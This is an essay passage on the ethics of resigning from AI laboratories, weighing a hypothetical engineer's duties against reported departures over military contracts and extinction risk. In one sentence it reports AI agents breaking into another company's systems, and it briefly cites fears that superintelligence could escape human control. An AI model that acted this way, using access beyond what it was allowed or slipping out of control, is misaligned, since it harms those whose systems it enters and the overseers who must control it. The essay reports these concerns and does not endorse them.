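People must usually give up more to stop contributing to harm than to rescue someone from it. A passer-by needn't sell his house to pay for a stranger's operation, but a factory owner who is poisoning the river may have to sell her house to stop. Lena's resignation would prevent 4,150 expected deaths, according to the earlier replaceability calculation. Even if that figure were a hundred times too high, she would still prevent about 40, and losing a bonus would not excuse her from resigning. She may have no duty to resign if her replacement would be more dangerous, or if she really can get the models retested by staying.

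Some colleagues have better excuses for staying. Suppose an engineer on a common American work visa would have 60 days after leaving to find another job or obtain another legal status, and his daughter depends on the company's health insurance. Few people would blame him for staying for now. But this excuses him only until he can leave without such hardship, so he should be looking for another employer. In the meantime, he could ask to join a team whose work adds less to the danger.

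### Leaving over military contracts

Several researchers left Google DeepMind in 2026 over military uses of AI. Alex Turner, who had worked on alignment there for more than two years, announced his resignation in July. He said that the agreement Google had signed with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Before resigning, he had organised a petition of more than 250 employees and sent the laboratory's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV. Google says that it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that these commitments aren't binding.

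Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google after three years and said that its push into military AI made her "feel ashamed to work" there. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, doubted that Google could monitor how the US military used its models, especially on classified systems. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* relays both accounts from the BBC. Google says that staff have channels for raising concerns and that it prohibits retaliation, but some current and former employees told the BBC they feared that speaking publicly would hurt their careers.

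These objections concern a particular customer and what it might do with the product, so they resemble the wartime suppliers' cases more than Lena's. A company could answer them without giving up AI, for example by writing enforceable limits into the contract and letting outsiders check compliance. An engineer could also move to a company that doesn't sell to armies. Kirsch's point is the hardest to answer, because a supplier can't honestly promise how a customer will use a model without being able to see that use.

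### Leaving over extinction

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as AI approached human abilities. To keep his shares, he had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He refused to accept the kind of silence that Rotblat had accepted, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. His resignation had an unusually clear effect. Press reports, some of them about his refusal, led OpenAI to release former employees from such agreements, and he kept his shares.

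Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". He blamed several connected crises, not just AI. He also wrote about the pressure to set aside what matters most, but did not cite a particular decision by the company. The letter may be sincere, but readers cannot tell from it what Anthropic would have to change.

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, resigned in September 2026. He thought that companies might build superintelligence within a few years, that it might escape their control, and that their models were improving much faster than anyone's understanding of how to align them. He pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems that summer. He was still optimistic that people could develop AI safely if the companies coordinated instead of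 racing, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*.

The effect of Chughtai's resignation is hard to show. The heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace days before he left, so he cannot have caused those calls. He left shortly after Jacob Coxon and may have made it harder to dismiss Coxon as an isolated case. But if both men were responding to the same incidents, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

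Better contract terms would not satisfy someone who leaves over the risk of extinction, and neither would a move to a rival racing just as fast. Turner, who resigned over the Pentagon, now makes this broader argument too. He told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own, but asked how soon another company would catch up if both stopped. He therefore wants the United States and China to coordinate. One company's restraint, like one engineer's resignation, may achieve little because others can continue the work, but Turner thinks both are still worthwhile.

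Turner and Chughtai worked on safety, which makes the effect of their leaving harder to judge than Lena's would be. If a safety researcher's work was reducing the risk, the laboratory loses that work when she leaves, and her warning or her next job has to make up for it. If Lena left, her laboratory would lose work that makes its models more capable, so she could justify leaving even if no newspaper mentioned it.

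### What leavers may still owe

If Lena resigns, the laboratory will keep her methods and probably use them in its next model, so she will probably still have contributed to it. If she wrongly helped to expose people to danger, she may owe them something that leaving doesn't provide, in proportion to what she did and what she can still change.

She can help most by sharing information. Before she leaves, she should tell Ines, the tester, which of her changes make old test results unreliable, because her replacement may take months to work this out. She should avoid signing away her freedom to criticise the laboratory, even if refusing costs her money. If she speaks publicly, she should describe decisions that someone can check, such as a release that went ahead on out-of-date tests. She may still have to keep some secrets, since publishing a method for training models cheaply would help every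 rival laboratory.

She should also consider whether to keep her shares. If she does, she will grow richer as the laboratory races ahead, and people may reasonably wonder whether she has softened her criticism to protect the shares' value. She could sell them and give some of the money to people working to reduce the danger, though this would not undo her work at the laboratory. Someone with debts or a sick parent would have good reason to give less.

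Rotblat spent half a century campaigning against nuclear weapons, but it would be unreasonable to demand this of everyone who quits. An engineer who made one training method cheaper need not campaign for the rest of her life, but she does owe a truthful answer to the next graduate who asks whether to take her old job.
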